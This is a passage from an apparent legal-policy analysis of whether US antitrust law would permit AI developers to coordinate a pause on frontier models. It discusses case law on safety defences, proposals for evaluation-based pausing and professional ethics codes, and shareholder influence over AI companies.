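Verification might also support a pause without any contract. Suppose two companies face the same choice every month, and each values a payoff next month at 90 percent of the same payoff now. If both keep pausing, each gets 3 a month, which is worth 30 in total. A company that secretly resumes gets 4 a month until its competitor finds out, and then 1 a month because both are racing again. If the competitor finds out after one month, the cheater's total is only 13. Cheating is worth more than pausing only if the company can hide it for at least eleven months.

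Reliable public reports on what each developer was training might therefore let companies pause simply because each expected the others to keep pausing. *Brooke Group* suggests that this would be lawful if the companies had not agreed to it. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could produce such reports, and he called their access the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Each company also has a safety reason to admit the evaluators, whatever its competitors do.

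But the calculation assumes that a company that cheats loses its advantage as soon as its competitor resumes. In AI, a head start of a few months might last, especially if the new model helped to build the next one, so the reports would have to reveal cheating much sooner. If the companies designed the reporting system together, they would also be agreeing to exchange information about their future products. A plaintiff could challenge that agreement in itself and use it as evidence of a pact to pause.

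## Whether a pause would be condemned outright or weighed

If a plaintiff proves that several developers agreed to pause, the outcome may depend on whether the court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason. Under the rule of reason, the burden of proof shifts between the two sides, as Ahn (2023) explains in *Procompetitive Justifications in Antitrust Cases Related to Companies' Coordination on Technology Development*. A subscriber who sued would first have to show that the pause substantially harmed customers in a particular market. The developers could respond by showing that it benefited competition. The subscriber could still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement, such as sharing test results and letting each company decide what to do, would have achieved the same benefit.

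Courts sometimes take a middle course called a "quick look". If a restraint obviously tends to harm competition, the judge skips a full study of the market and presumes the restraint is illegal, but lets the defendants try to justify it.

### Why courts rarely excuse limits on output

The best-known exception to the per se rule for a limit on output is *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla* (1984). The U.S. Supreme Court was reviewing a television plan by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college athletics. The plan capped the number of football games on television and limited each college to six appearances in two years. When a group of colleges signed a more generous contract with NBC, the NCAA threatened to punish any that went through with it, in other sports as well as football. The trial judge called this a "classic cartel".

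The Supreme Court agreed that the plan fixed prices and limited output. But it used the rule of reason, because some restraints between competing colleges are "essential if the product is to be available at all". Two teams cannot play each other unless they agree on the size of the field, and if only one college refused to pay its athletes, it might soon stop winning.

This reasoning is hard to apply to AI, because Anthropic can train and sell a model without an agreement with Google. The developers might reply that their real product is a model customers can trust, which needs common rules, but millions of people already pay for models that no common body has certified.

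A pause would be new to the courts, and Felstead lists judges' lack of experience with an arrangement as one reason not to apply the per se rule. However, the U.S. Supreme Court said that its decision in the NCAA case did not rest on inexperience, and that horizontal limits on output are generally dangerous enough to condemn without studying the industry. The judge in *Texas v. BlackRock* relied on novelty, but only for the investors, and developers that paused would be in the position of the coal companies.

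The NCAA still lost under the rule of reason. The Court put a heavy burden on it to justify the limit, even without proof of market power, and struck down the plan. The NCAA said the plan protected ticket sales, but it let networks show games while other colleges were playing. AI developers could also lose even if they persuaded a judge to weigh their pause under the rule of reason.

### Restraints that serve a joint project

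Competitors have a better chance if the restraint is a small part of something useful they do together. In *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898), Judge William Howard Taft wrote that a restraint could be lawful if it was ancillary to the main purpose of a lawful contract and necessary to it. The pipe makers in that case had no such purpose, since they had only let a committee fix their bids. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in the NCAA case similarly distinguished the colleges from competitors with "no legitimate cooperative relationship".

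Ahn describes two later cases in which cooperation kept the Supreme Court from condemning joint pricing outright. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), organizations representing composers sold a single licence covering all their members' music. This looked like price-fixing, but no composer could have offered such a licence alone, so the Court told the lower court to use the rule of reason. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), Texaco and Shell had combined their petrol businesses in the western United States. The Court held that setting one price for the combined business was not illegal per se, because the two companies no longer competed there.

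Suppose two developers jointly build a model that finds software flaws, and agree not to release it until software companies have fixed the worst ones. That restraint is probably ancillary because it limits only what they made together. If they also promise to stop training their own separate models, that promise is probably not ancillary, because it restricts work outside the joint project.

PolyGram and Warner jointly distributed a recording of the Three Tenors' 1998 concert, but each also had an older Three Tenors album to sell. They agreed to suspend discounts and advertising for the older albums for ten weeks. The FTC found this illegal, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision after an abbreviated "quick look" review. The joint recording was legitimate, but the agreement restricted products outside that venture, and its short duration did not excuse it.

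OpenAI's charter promise to help a safety-conscious competitor falls between these examples. If OpenAI really joined the other project, its promise to stop competing would resemble a restraint Taft considered acceptable, a partner's promise not to compete with the partnership. Felstead finds the clause too vague to judge, because the charter says only that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A court would also notice that customers had lost one of very few frontier developers.

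### How evaluation-based pausing would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) is, in Felstead's view, the most developed proposal for a pause. Developers would stop when tests revealed a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone attack a power grid. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, including fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular uses. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
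3. Other developers learn of the failure. They too stop developing and releasing similar models, and publish no related research.
4. While work is paused, researchers analyse the capability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Testing models and investigating a danger together resemble the work of the flour mills' grain laboratory, and a developer may stop work on its own failed model at any time. The main antitrust problem is in the third step. If one developer's model fails in March and takes until June to fix, a competitor that had planned to release a similar model in April also waits under the scheme. Its customers lose two months' use of a model that may have passed every test.

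The competitor may have its own good reasons to wait, because a similar model could well have the same dangerous capability. If so, the warning alone would make it stop, and a promise to stop would add only legal risk. The promise matters when the competitor would rather carry on. That is when the scheme does most for safety, but also when it most clearly restricts competition.

The size of the restriction depends on what counts as a similar model. If "similar" covers only models trained by the same unusual method, a failure might delay one or two products. If it covers every model of comparable ability, one failure could halt every frontier model. A published threshold for resuming, which each company can reach at its own speed, restricts competition less than a joint decision about when everyone may start again.

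### The four versions and their risks

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead's assessment depends mainly on what the developers promise and to whom.

| Version | What developers commit to | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to stop | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to have a third party test their models, to report failures to each other, and to pause until they reach the thresholds | A considerable risk that a court would condemn it per se |
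| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, under which one company's failure also stops the others | More defensible, but still much like a joint limit on output |
| Legal requirement | Nothing to each other, because a law or regulation orders them to pause | No violation |

Voluntary pausing leaves each developer free to ignore the public pressure, as every developer did after the 2023 open letter.

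Under the pausing agreement, developers might argue that they had not limited output, since they would still sell their existing models and had only stopped research on new ones. This defence is weak, because Felstead treats research, development and supply together, and customers would still have to wait longer for the next model. The developers could also argue that a pause triggered by a failed test is less arbitrary than a cap on televised football. That might persuade a judge to weigh the pause, but the judge would first have to look beyond the agreement's form.

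The argument for the rule of reason is better if developers use a mutual auditor. Felstead suggests that the case could be "colourable" if the auditor were independent and used objective tests, with no discretion over the results. The comparison is with industries like college football, where competitors need common rules to have a product to sell. Felstead also asks whether the auditor could qualify as a standards organization, though the 2004 act would then protect the auditor and not the developers.

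A court might treat the auditor's two rules differently. A developer's promise not to sell a model that fails is ancillary to certification, since a certificate would be worthless if companies could sell failed models under it. The other rule makes a company withhold a model that passed if a competitor's model failed. Certification does not require this, so the developers would need another justification. The obvious one is public safety, which courts may refuse to consider.

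Under the last version, developers need a legal duty, and official encouragement to cooperate is not enough. Felstead wants any new federal guidelines to explain when an agreement to pause could be judged under the rule of reason. Other commenters disagree about how lenient the guidelines should be. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* requested a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, pointing out that courts commonly judge legitimate joint ventures under the rule of reason. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* urged the agencies to abandon safe harbours and emphasize the per se rule. The institutes may disagree less about a pause than about research, since a bare promise to stop is not a joint venture.

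### Ethical rules for AI engineers

Developers might also avoid the per se rule by leaving the restriction to a professional body. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, considers a code of ethics, like those of doctors and lawyers, that would forbid AI engineers to build unsafe systems. He thinks a court might weigh such a rule if it met three conditions:

- a professional body adopts it
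- it does not directly affect prices or the level of output
- it aims to correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying

O'Keefe draws these conditions from cases about other professions. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down minimum fees for lawyers, but noted that it might treat some professional practices differently from ordinary business. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court required a fuller examination of dentists' restrictions on advertisements that promised low prices, because patients find it hard to check what dentists tell them. O'Keefe argues that AI engineers likewise know far more than their clients about whether a system is safe.

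He says only that there is a "colorable argument" for judging the rule under the rule of reason, not that it would survive that test or be legal. He also warns that the benefit must reach the customers who buy the AI, and that protecting the general public does not count.

That warning excludes some of the worst dangers. A ban on deceptive systems would protect buyers, because a company that buys an AI accountant cannot easily tell whether it will hide its mistakes. But a criminal who buys a model that is good at breaking into banks wants that ability, so a ban on selling it would instead protect the banks and their depositors, who might never have bought the model.

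The condition about output is also difficult. O'Keefe argues that refusing to make a product at all differs from making less of it to raise its price. The argument fits a permanent ban on one kind of dangerous system better than a six-month halt by companies that all intend to release their models afterwards.

He thinks a court would be more sympathetic because engineers arguably have no financial interest in the rule. But many AI engineers own shares in their employers, and a pause could save those employers a great deal of money, so the body would have to be independent of the developers. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a meeting to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a safety code. The Supreme Court recognized that private safety standards can help competition, but only if experts judge the merits and the procedure keeps out commercial bias. *Governing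 AI Without Agencies*, an article on self-regulatory organizations that treats antitrust as their main legal limit, also emphasizes transparent procedures and carefully limited exchanges of information.

O'Keefe prefers a comparison with medical ethics. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the rule of reason to an ethical rule against associating with practitioners whose methods lacked a scientific basis. Doctors had used the rule to shun chiropractors. The doctors eventually lost, and the same appeals court upheld that result in 1990. The California dentists won when a lower court reconsidered their case. Courts may therefore weigh a professional rule where they would condemn a pact between companies outright, but the professionals defending the rule can still lose.

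O'Keefe also points to engineers' existing ethical duties. In 2015, for example, the National Society of Professional Engineers' review board advised that a computer engineer could not ethically write software that understated pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to a safety rule of this kind. But a rule against falsifying a measurement leaves companies free to compete in every honest way, so the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of how courts would treat a rule that stopped a whole line of research.

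### The carmakers accused of delaying pollution controls

The closest historical parallel to an agreement not to innovate comes from the car industry. On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls. According to TIME's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the government had encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution. Chrysler warned that the charges would inhibit this joint work. AI developers' lawyers now have a similar worry about joint work on safety.

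One of the devices fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all their cars from the 1963 models onward, but the Justice Department said they could have done so a year earlier. Fifteen states later made similar allegations in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They said some manufacturers had been willing to fit the device sooner, but that the companies had agreed to install such equipment only on a uniform date. The companies had also allegedly agreed to restrict publicity about their research.

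No court decided whether the carmakers' agreement was illegal per se, so the case shows what enforcers objected to but not which test a judge would have used. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The carmakers denied wrongdoing and settled in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that defendants accept without admitting a violation.

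The decree's later history makes the objection clearer. It originally stopped the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and making joint statements to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms to allow lawful joint research and joint statements, and the companies only had to report agreements that restricted publicity. But for another five years they could not agree to delay a device or to limit each other's decisions about when to install it.

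An agreement among AI developers to delay a dangerous capability would take a similar form. A few companies with most of the market would decide together when a new technology reached customers, although some could have released it sooner. Alaga and Schuett's rule against publishing related research also resembles the alleged limit on publicity.

The carmakers allegedly delayed something that made their products less harmful, while the developers would delay something harmful. This difference matters a great deal morally, but perhaps much less in antitrust law. Enforcers have been suspicious of joint decisions that slowed pollution control, but they later also investigated carmakers' deal with California, which advanced it, as Law360's *How Companies Can Conspire To Save The Planet* recounts.

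The lawsuits that followed the 1969 case also suggest that courts may ignore the moral difference. States and cities wanted the carmakers to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California assumed that there had been some agreement to delay, but dismissed the claims because antitrust law protects competition and not air quality. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 1976, describing the harm as "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). By the same reasoning, courts may not count safety benefits in favour of AI companies that agree to delay a technology.

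AI subscribers would not face the same obstacle, because the overcharge that the *Buist* plaintiffs allege is an economic harm. The states complained about the air that everyone breathed, and did not allege a conspiracy in the sale of cars. Delaying an AI capability may therefore be easier to sue over than delaying a pollution control, though it may also be easier to defend in public.

The developers' motives would probably look better than the carmakers'. A carmaker that delayed installing a pollution control avoided an expense and probably lost few customers, while a developer that holds back its best model gives up sales. That makes the developer's concern about safety more believable, although sincerity would still be no defence.

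Developers would come closest to the alleged car conspiracy if they agreed to delay a safeguard. Suppose four companies plan to add a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks but also annoys legitimate programmers. Each fears losing customers if it moves first, so they agree to introduce it together in six months, even though one of them could have been ready next week. They could avoid this antitrust problem by agreeing only on how to test the filter and leaving each company free to introduce it as soon as it likes.

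## Whether safety can justify a restraint

Developers who persuade a court to weigh the benefits of their pause still have to show a benefit that the court will count. The benefit they care about most is preventing harm. American courts have rejected similar arguments from engineers, dentists, defence lawyers and college sports officials. The courts' reasoning leaves real room for common safety standards but very little for a pause.

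### The engineers who refused to bid

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges and factories. In 1964 it adopted an ethical rule against competitive bidding. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing a fee. If the client and engineer could not agree on a fee, the client could approach another engineer, but could never compare two engineers' prices. An engineer whose client insisted on seeing a price first had to withdraw.

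When the government sued in 1972, the society admitted the essential facts and defended the rule as a safety measure. It argued that good design takes expensive testing and calculation, so engineers who had to bid low would skimp on both. Clients would give the work to the lowest bidder regardless of skill, and the public would be in danger. Askell and colleagues make much the same argument about AI companies that race each other.

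The trial court never decided whether bidding had led to dangerous work, because it thought the answer made no difference, and the Supreme Court agreed. A court could therefore refuse to consider AI developers' evidence that their race is dangerous, even if that evidence is excellent.

The Court explained that under the rule of reason, defendants can justify a restraint only with arguments about competition. When Congress passed the Sherman Act, it decided that competition is good for the public, and that policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". The Court called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

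It also thought the defence helped prove the government's case, because the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than they would have been under bidding. A pause has the same problem, because it reduces the danger only if new models arrive later than they would have under competition, and this delay is the injury the *Buist* plaintiffs allege.

The justices accepted that competition sometimes produces defective work, but they assumed that customers who can choose freely generally get better safety as well as better prices. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if made badly, so the justices concluded that an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

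### What the Court left open

Only five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but wanted to leave open the possibility that a profession could defend a restraint by citing benefits other than increased competition. For example, a medical association that sets minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors but still serve an important purpose.

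Blackmun thought the engineers would lose anyway because their rule was far too broad. It applied even if a client gave several engineers the same full description of a project, so that they all knew what they were bidding on. By his reasoning, a pause on every frontier model would be harder to defend than a pause on models that had failed a particular test. But his opinion does not bind other courts.

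The majority did say that ethical rules can promote competition, and that the society could ask the trial court to approve a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. AI developers could probably adopt a similar rule against advertising misleading test results.

In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court also noted that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is marketed, if these did not harm competition and served mainly to protect the public or shield the seller from liability. Its example was a case about a maker of hair products that let wholesalers sell its professional range only to the beauty trade. A developer could likewise forbid resellers from offering its best hacking model to customers they have not checked. This reasoning covers a company's control over its own product, so it does not help competitors who want to control each other's.

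The Court also did not object to caution by individuals. A client may decide that quality matters more than price, and an engineer may refuse to quote a fee before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the society preferred. But this did not entitle the engineers to make the same choice for every other client.

### Dentists, defence lawyers and college athletes

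In the 1970s dental insurers tried to save money by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and asked dentists for x-rays to check what patients needed. A federation of fewer than 100 Indiana dentists agreed not to send the x-rays. In *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously condemned the agreement under the rule of reason, because the dentists had jointly withheld a service that their customers wanted.

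The dentists argued that x-rays alone are a poor basis for a diagnosis, so insurers who relied on them might refuse to pay for necessary care. The Court found this argument "flawed both legally and factually". Legally, it repeated the engineers' argument, since the dentists were claiming that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. Factually, the dentists had no evidence that any patient had suffered.

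The government had not asked the Court to rule on the legal point. In a reply brief published by the U.S. Department of Justice, its lawyers wrote that the Court did not need to decide how to treat claims about the quality of care, because the dentists had not supported theirs with facts. The Court added that the evidence would have been too weak even if concern for patients could sometimes justify such a restraint. AI developers' lawyers might quote that remark, but the Court only assumed the point for the sake of argument.

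The dentists also claimed that Indiana law forbade the way insurers' staff used the x-rays. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice just because it is illegal. Developers who believe a new kind of model breaks the law can report it to the authorities, but that belief alone does not entitle them to agree to keep it off the market.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. It did so even though it assumed that the old fees were unreasonably low, that the increase had given poor defendants better representation, and that the city would not have paid more without the boycott. A court could similarly accept everything that developers say about the dangers of AI and still find their pause illegal.

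The First Amendment protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who demanded equal treatment. Those residents were customers who sought no special advantage for themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the lawyers from them and denied this protection to competitors who "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition". Developers might reply that they want only to prevent a disaster, whereas the lawyers wanted more money. But developers are also competitors, and they would save the cost of their next training runs.

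In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that these older decisions still apply. College athletes had challenged limits on the education-related benefits that colleges could give them, and the NCAA replied that it served the non-commercial purpose of higher education. The justices cited the engineers and the lawyers as defendants who had sought special treatment because of "social objectives beyond enhancing competition". They wrote that the Court had regularly refused such requests, and they refused the NCAA's as well.

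In NCAA v. Alston, the Supreme Court did not decide whether more competition in one market can justify less in another, a question that could matter for AI. The NCAA's limits on compensation harmed athletes, but it claimed that they benefited fans, who are customers in a different market. The American Antitrust Institute argued that courts should not accept this trade-off, but the Court expressed no view because the athletes had not raised the objection.

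### When a safety standard is lawful

Courts are more willing to accept safety standards, although these can restrict competition. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that competitors who agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make or buy some products. The Court accepted that a standard can still help competition if impartial experts set it.

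That case concerned conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Almost all of it was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began selling a plastic kind. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, had to decide whether to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many state and local governments copied into law. There was some scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, but one of the association's professional panels approved it.

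The steel companies and their allies then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic at the annual meeting, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The jury found that Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, had not broken the association's rules and had genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury still found the company liable and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million before trebling. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987, so the steel companies may have exaggerated the danger.

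The U.S. Supreme Court decided only that the protection for lobbying did not cover Allied Tube, and did not set out a full test for private standards. But it noted that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than those who only agree on one. An AI standards body would therefore face fairly little antitrust risk if it published a test of whether a model helps hackers, let independent experts set the pass mark, and left companies free to sell models without its certificate. The risk would be much greater if its members also agreed to keep uncertified models off the market, for instance by persuading cloud companies not to host them.

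Competitors can also harm customers by jointly refusing a safety device. In the 1990s Stephen Gass invented a system that detects when a person touches a table saw's blade, then stops and retracts the blade so quickly that the user usually suffers only a small nick. His company, SawStop, offered the system to the large saw manufacturers, and several were impressed.

According to the allegations in the Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the manufacturers met in October 2001, decided that either all of them would adopt the device or none would, and then chose not to adopt it. They were allegedly worried about lawsuits. If one company sold a saw with the device, injured customers could argue that every other saw was defective. If none did, the manufacturers could keep telling juries that the technology was not viable.

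SawStop then asked Underwriters Laboratories, a private organization that writes safety standards, to require the device on all table saws. The proposal failed, and SawStop alleged that the manufacturers controlled the responsible panel and had voted as a bloc. The Fourth Circuit let SawStop's boycott claim proceed, but agreed with the trial judge that SawStop had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy over the standards.

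SawStop later lost because it had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018). The courts therefore never decided whether the manufacturers had agreed to reject its device. Each manufacturer may have had its own reasons for rejecting it. The device was untested in the marketplace and did not prevent some other common injuries, and SawStop wanted about 8 percent of the wholesale price.

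AI developers could be tempted in the same way. Suppose one of them invents a reliable way to stop a chatbot from encouraging delusions. Its competitors might fear that juries would find them negligent for not using it, and agree that none of them will use it. A court that enforced antitrust law against that agreement would make AI safer.

They might even cite safety in their defence. At least one person in the saw industry thought the device could lead users to drop other precautions, and AI companies could say the same about a new safeguard. If judges accepted safety as a defence, they would have to consider that argument as well as the argument for a pause. One of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption partly because industries have so often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

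### Customers who cannot judge safety

The argument most likely to succeed under these rules is that customers cannot tell which models are safe, so a common standard improves competition. O'Keefe's case for an ethical code for AI engineers rests on the same market failure.

Suppose business customers would pay $30 a month for a model that keeps their data secure, and $16 for one that might leak it. A careful developer spends $25 a month on each customer, and a careless one spends $12. If customers cannot tell the two apart and think each equally likely, they will pay no more than $23. The careful developer then has to leave the market or become careless, and customers lose a product they would have been glad to buy. A test customers trust would let the careful developer charge up to $30 and stay in the market.

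A safety test would benefit competition by letting developers compete on safety and giving customers a choice they lacked before. It also fits the U.S. Supreme Court's statement in the dentists' case that a restraint might be lawful if it made a market work more efficiently. The test would give customers more information, unlike the restraints by the engineers and dentists, which withheld it.

The strongest objection is that testing provides this benefit without a pause. Once customers know that a model has failed, those who care about the danger can avoid it. A subscriber who sued over a pause would argue that labels provide the same benefit and restrict competition less. Developers could answer that testing takes time, but each could wait for its own results or sell the model with a warning that it is still untested.

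Developers might try to defend the pause itself as good for customers in the long run. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance of an accident so serious that governments ban the product, and the pause would cut that chance to 1 percent but cost customers $1 billion. If a ban would cost the same customers $100 billion, the pause would save them $2 billion on average, twice its cost.

This can also be described as a benefit to competition, since customers would expect to have more AI products in the end. But the result depends on the two percentages, which nobody can observe. The argument also assumes that developers will cause a disaster if they keep competing, and the engineers said the same about bidding. They too could have argued that one collapsed bridge would ruin everybody's business.

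### Harm to people outside the market

The other, morally stronger argument is that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. Felstead thinks this argument may have merit, and suggests that a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test.

A developer could add that the Court's reasoning in the engineers' case does not fit such risks. The justices assumed that competition improves safety because customers can choose a safer product. But a terrorist who wants a chatbot's help planning an epidemic would choose one because it is dangerous, and the people the epidemic kills would have no say in that choice. Competition for customers like the terrorist makes AI less safe.

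The strongest objection to this argument is that a court could accept it only by preferring less competition. The engineers could have made the same point, since a falling bridge kills people who never hired an engineer. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly considered harm "to the public at large" and said that such harm did not change the analysis. The Court was willing to assume that competition occasionally has bad results, but it still did not let judges ask whether competition had them in a particular case.

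AI might cause far more deaths than an unsafe bridge, but a danger that large is harder for a judge to weigh. Suppose a pause costs subscribers $1 billion and slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. If it lowers the chance by one in 10,000, it is worth $10 billion and the court should allow it. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it is worth only $100 million and the court should not. Those two estimates differ by a factor of 100, and experts could reasonably disagree by more than that.

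One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought the antitrust agencies lacked the expertise for this kind of balancing. The respondent also warned that if the agencies accepted one benefit unrelated to competition, companies would soon ask them to accept many others.

*Alston* left open whether benefits in one market can justify harm to competition in another, and developers could try to argue that they can. Delaying a model that is good at hacking banks, for example, would hurt chatbot subscribers but benefit bank customers. Even if courts can count benefits in another market, fewer thefts would not make the banks compete harder. The argument also would not cover harm to the victims of an epidemic, who may not be customers in any market the court is considering.

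A U.S. trial judge who sympathized with the developers would still have to follow *Professional Engineers*, even if European law leaves some room for benefits to the wider public. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the NCAA, as it had told the engineers, that a request for different treatment was "properly addressed to Congress". Congress has already changed the antitrust rules for farmers' cooperatives, insurers and newspapers. The July 2026 bill on AI security would let judges consider whether a joint delay reduces or increases the danger, which they must now ignore.

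## What shareholders of AI companies may do together

Investors who want AI developers to slow down can't rely on a safety defence, and neither can the developers. Founders control several of the companies, so investors also have less power than their holdings suggest. So far investors have mostly asked for information, which carries less antitrust risk than demanding a delay.

### Who owns the developers

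Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at an offer price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both sell models that compete with Claude. Google, Microsoft (another competitor) and chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD bought shares at the offer price in a $26 billion private sale.

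Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. Ordinary investors therefore cannot replace the board, however many shares they buy.

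Founders also control Alphabet, Google's parent company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have 52.7 percent of the votes, and BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, has 2.5 percent, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. Amazon and Microsoft give every share one vote, so large fund managers have more influence there. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, though later share sales may have reduced that. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors.

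BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run funds that track the S&P 500 share index, so each owns part of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. They also own part of Anthropic indirectly, through Amazon and Alphabet, which together hold 28 percent of it. A manager with 7 percent of both companies therefore has an interest of about 2 percent in Anthropic. Anthropic's listing lets index funds buy its shares directly, and they will have to once Anthropic joins the indexes they follow. Common ownership of AI developers will then increase, although the funds will gain little control over Anthropic.

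Google and Amazon have to be more careful than an index fund, because they compete with Anthropic. If Google asked Anthropic to postpone a model and Anthropic agreed, a court would probably treat this as an agreement between competitors, even though Google owns shares in Anthropic. The solely-for-investment exemption may not cover their stakes either, because Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners", who presumably want more than a financial return. Even without the exemption, a plaintiff challenging the stakes would have to show that they might substantially lessen competition.

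That plaintiff would probably look at the companies' contracts before looking at how they vote their shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much computing it uses. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own computing needs first. A supplier could slow Anthropic down by delivering computing power late, even if it owned no shares.

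### Directors who sit on two boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids an investor from putting the same safety expert on the boards of two competing AI developers, even if the aim is to make both more careful. There are exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing sales. The ban covers senior officers as well as directors, and a plaintiff does not have to prove that the shared director did any harm. The federal agencies also apply it to an investor that sends two different people to represent it on the two boards.

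Companies usually solve the problem of a shared director by having that person resign from one of the boards. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC was examining the directors the two companies shared. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board while regulators were examining their partnership. Section 8 does not mention observers, but an observer can hear when a company plans to release a model, and a plaintiff could use evidence that the observer passed this to a competitor. Investors take much less risk if they recommend different, independent experts to each company.

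### What shareholders have asked for

Under Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an investor who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Most of these votes are advisory. AI proposals in 2026 generally concerned board oversight, unethical use of data, false information, and effects on workers and the environment, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026).

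| Company and year | What the proposal requested | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.21% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use and AI development | 1.50% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | About 10% |
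| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether its human rights checks stop customers from misusing its AI and cloud services | Over 26% |

None of these proposals asked a company to delay or abandon a model. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* gives a result for Meta almost the same as the 9.93 percent that *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta* records for an earlier vote. The second report is from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), the investor network that Vanguard agreed to leave.

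Founders' votes explain part of the low support. Assuming Alphabet's insiders voted all their ten-vote shares with the board, about 38 percent of the other votes supported the data proposal and 29 percent supported the misinformation proposal. Even if every outside investor who voted had supported a proposal, it would have received only about 32 percent of the total vote.

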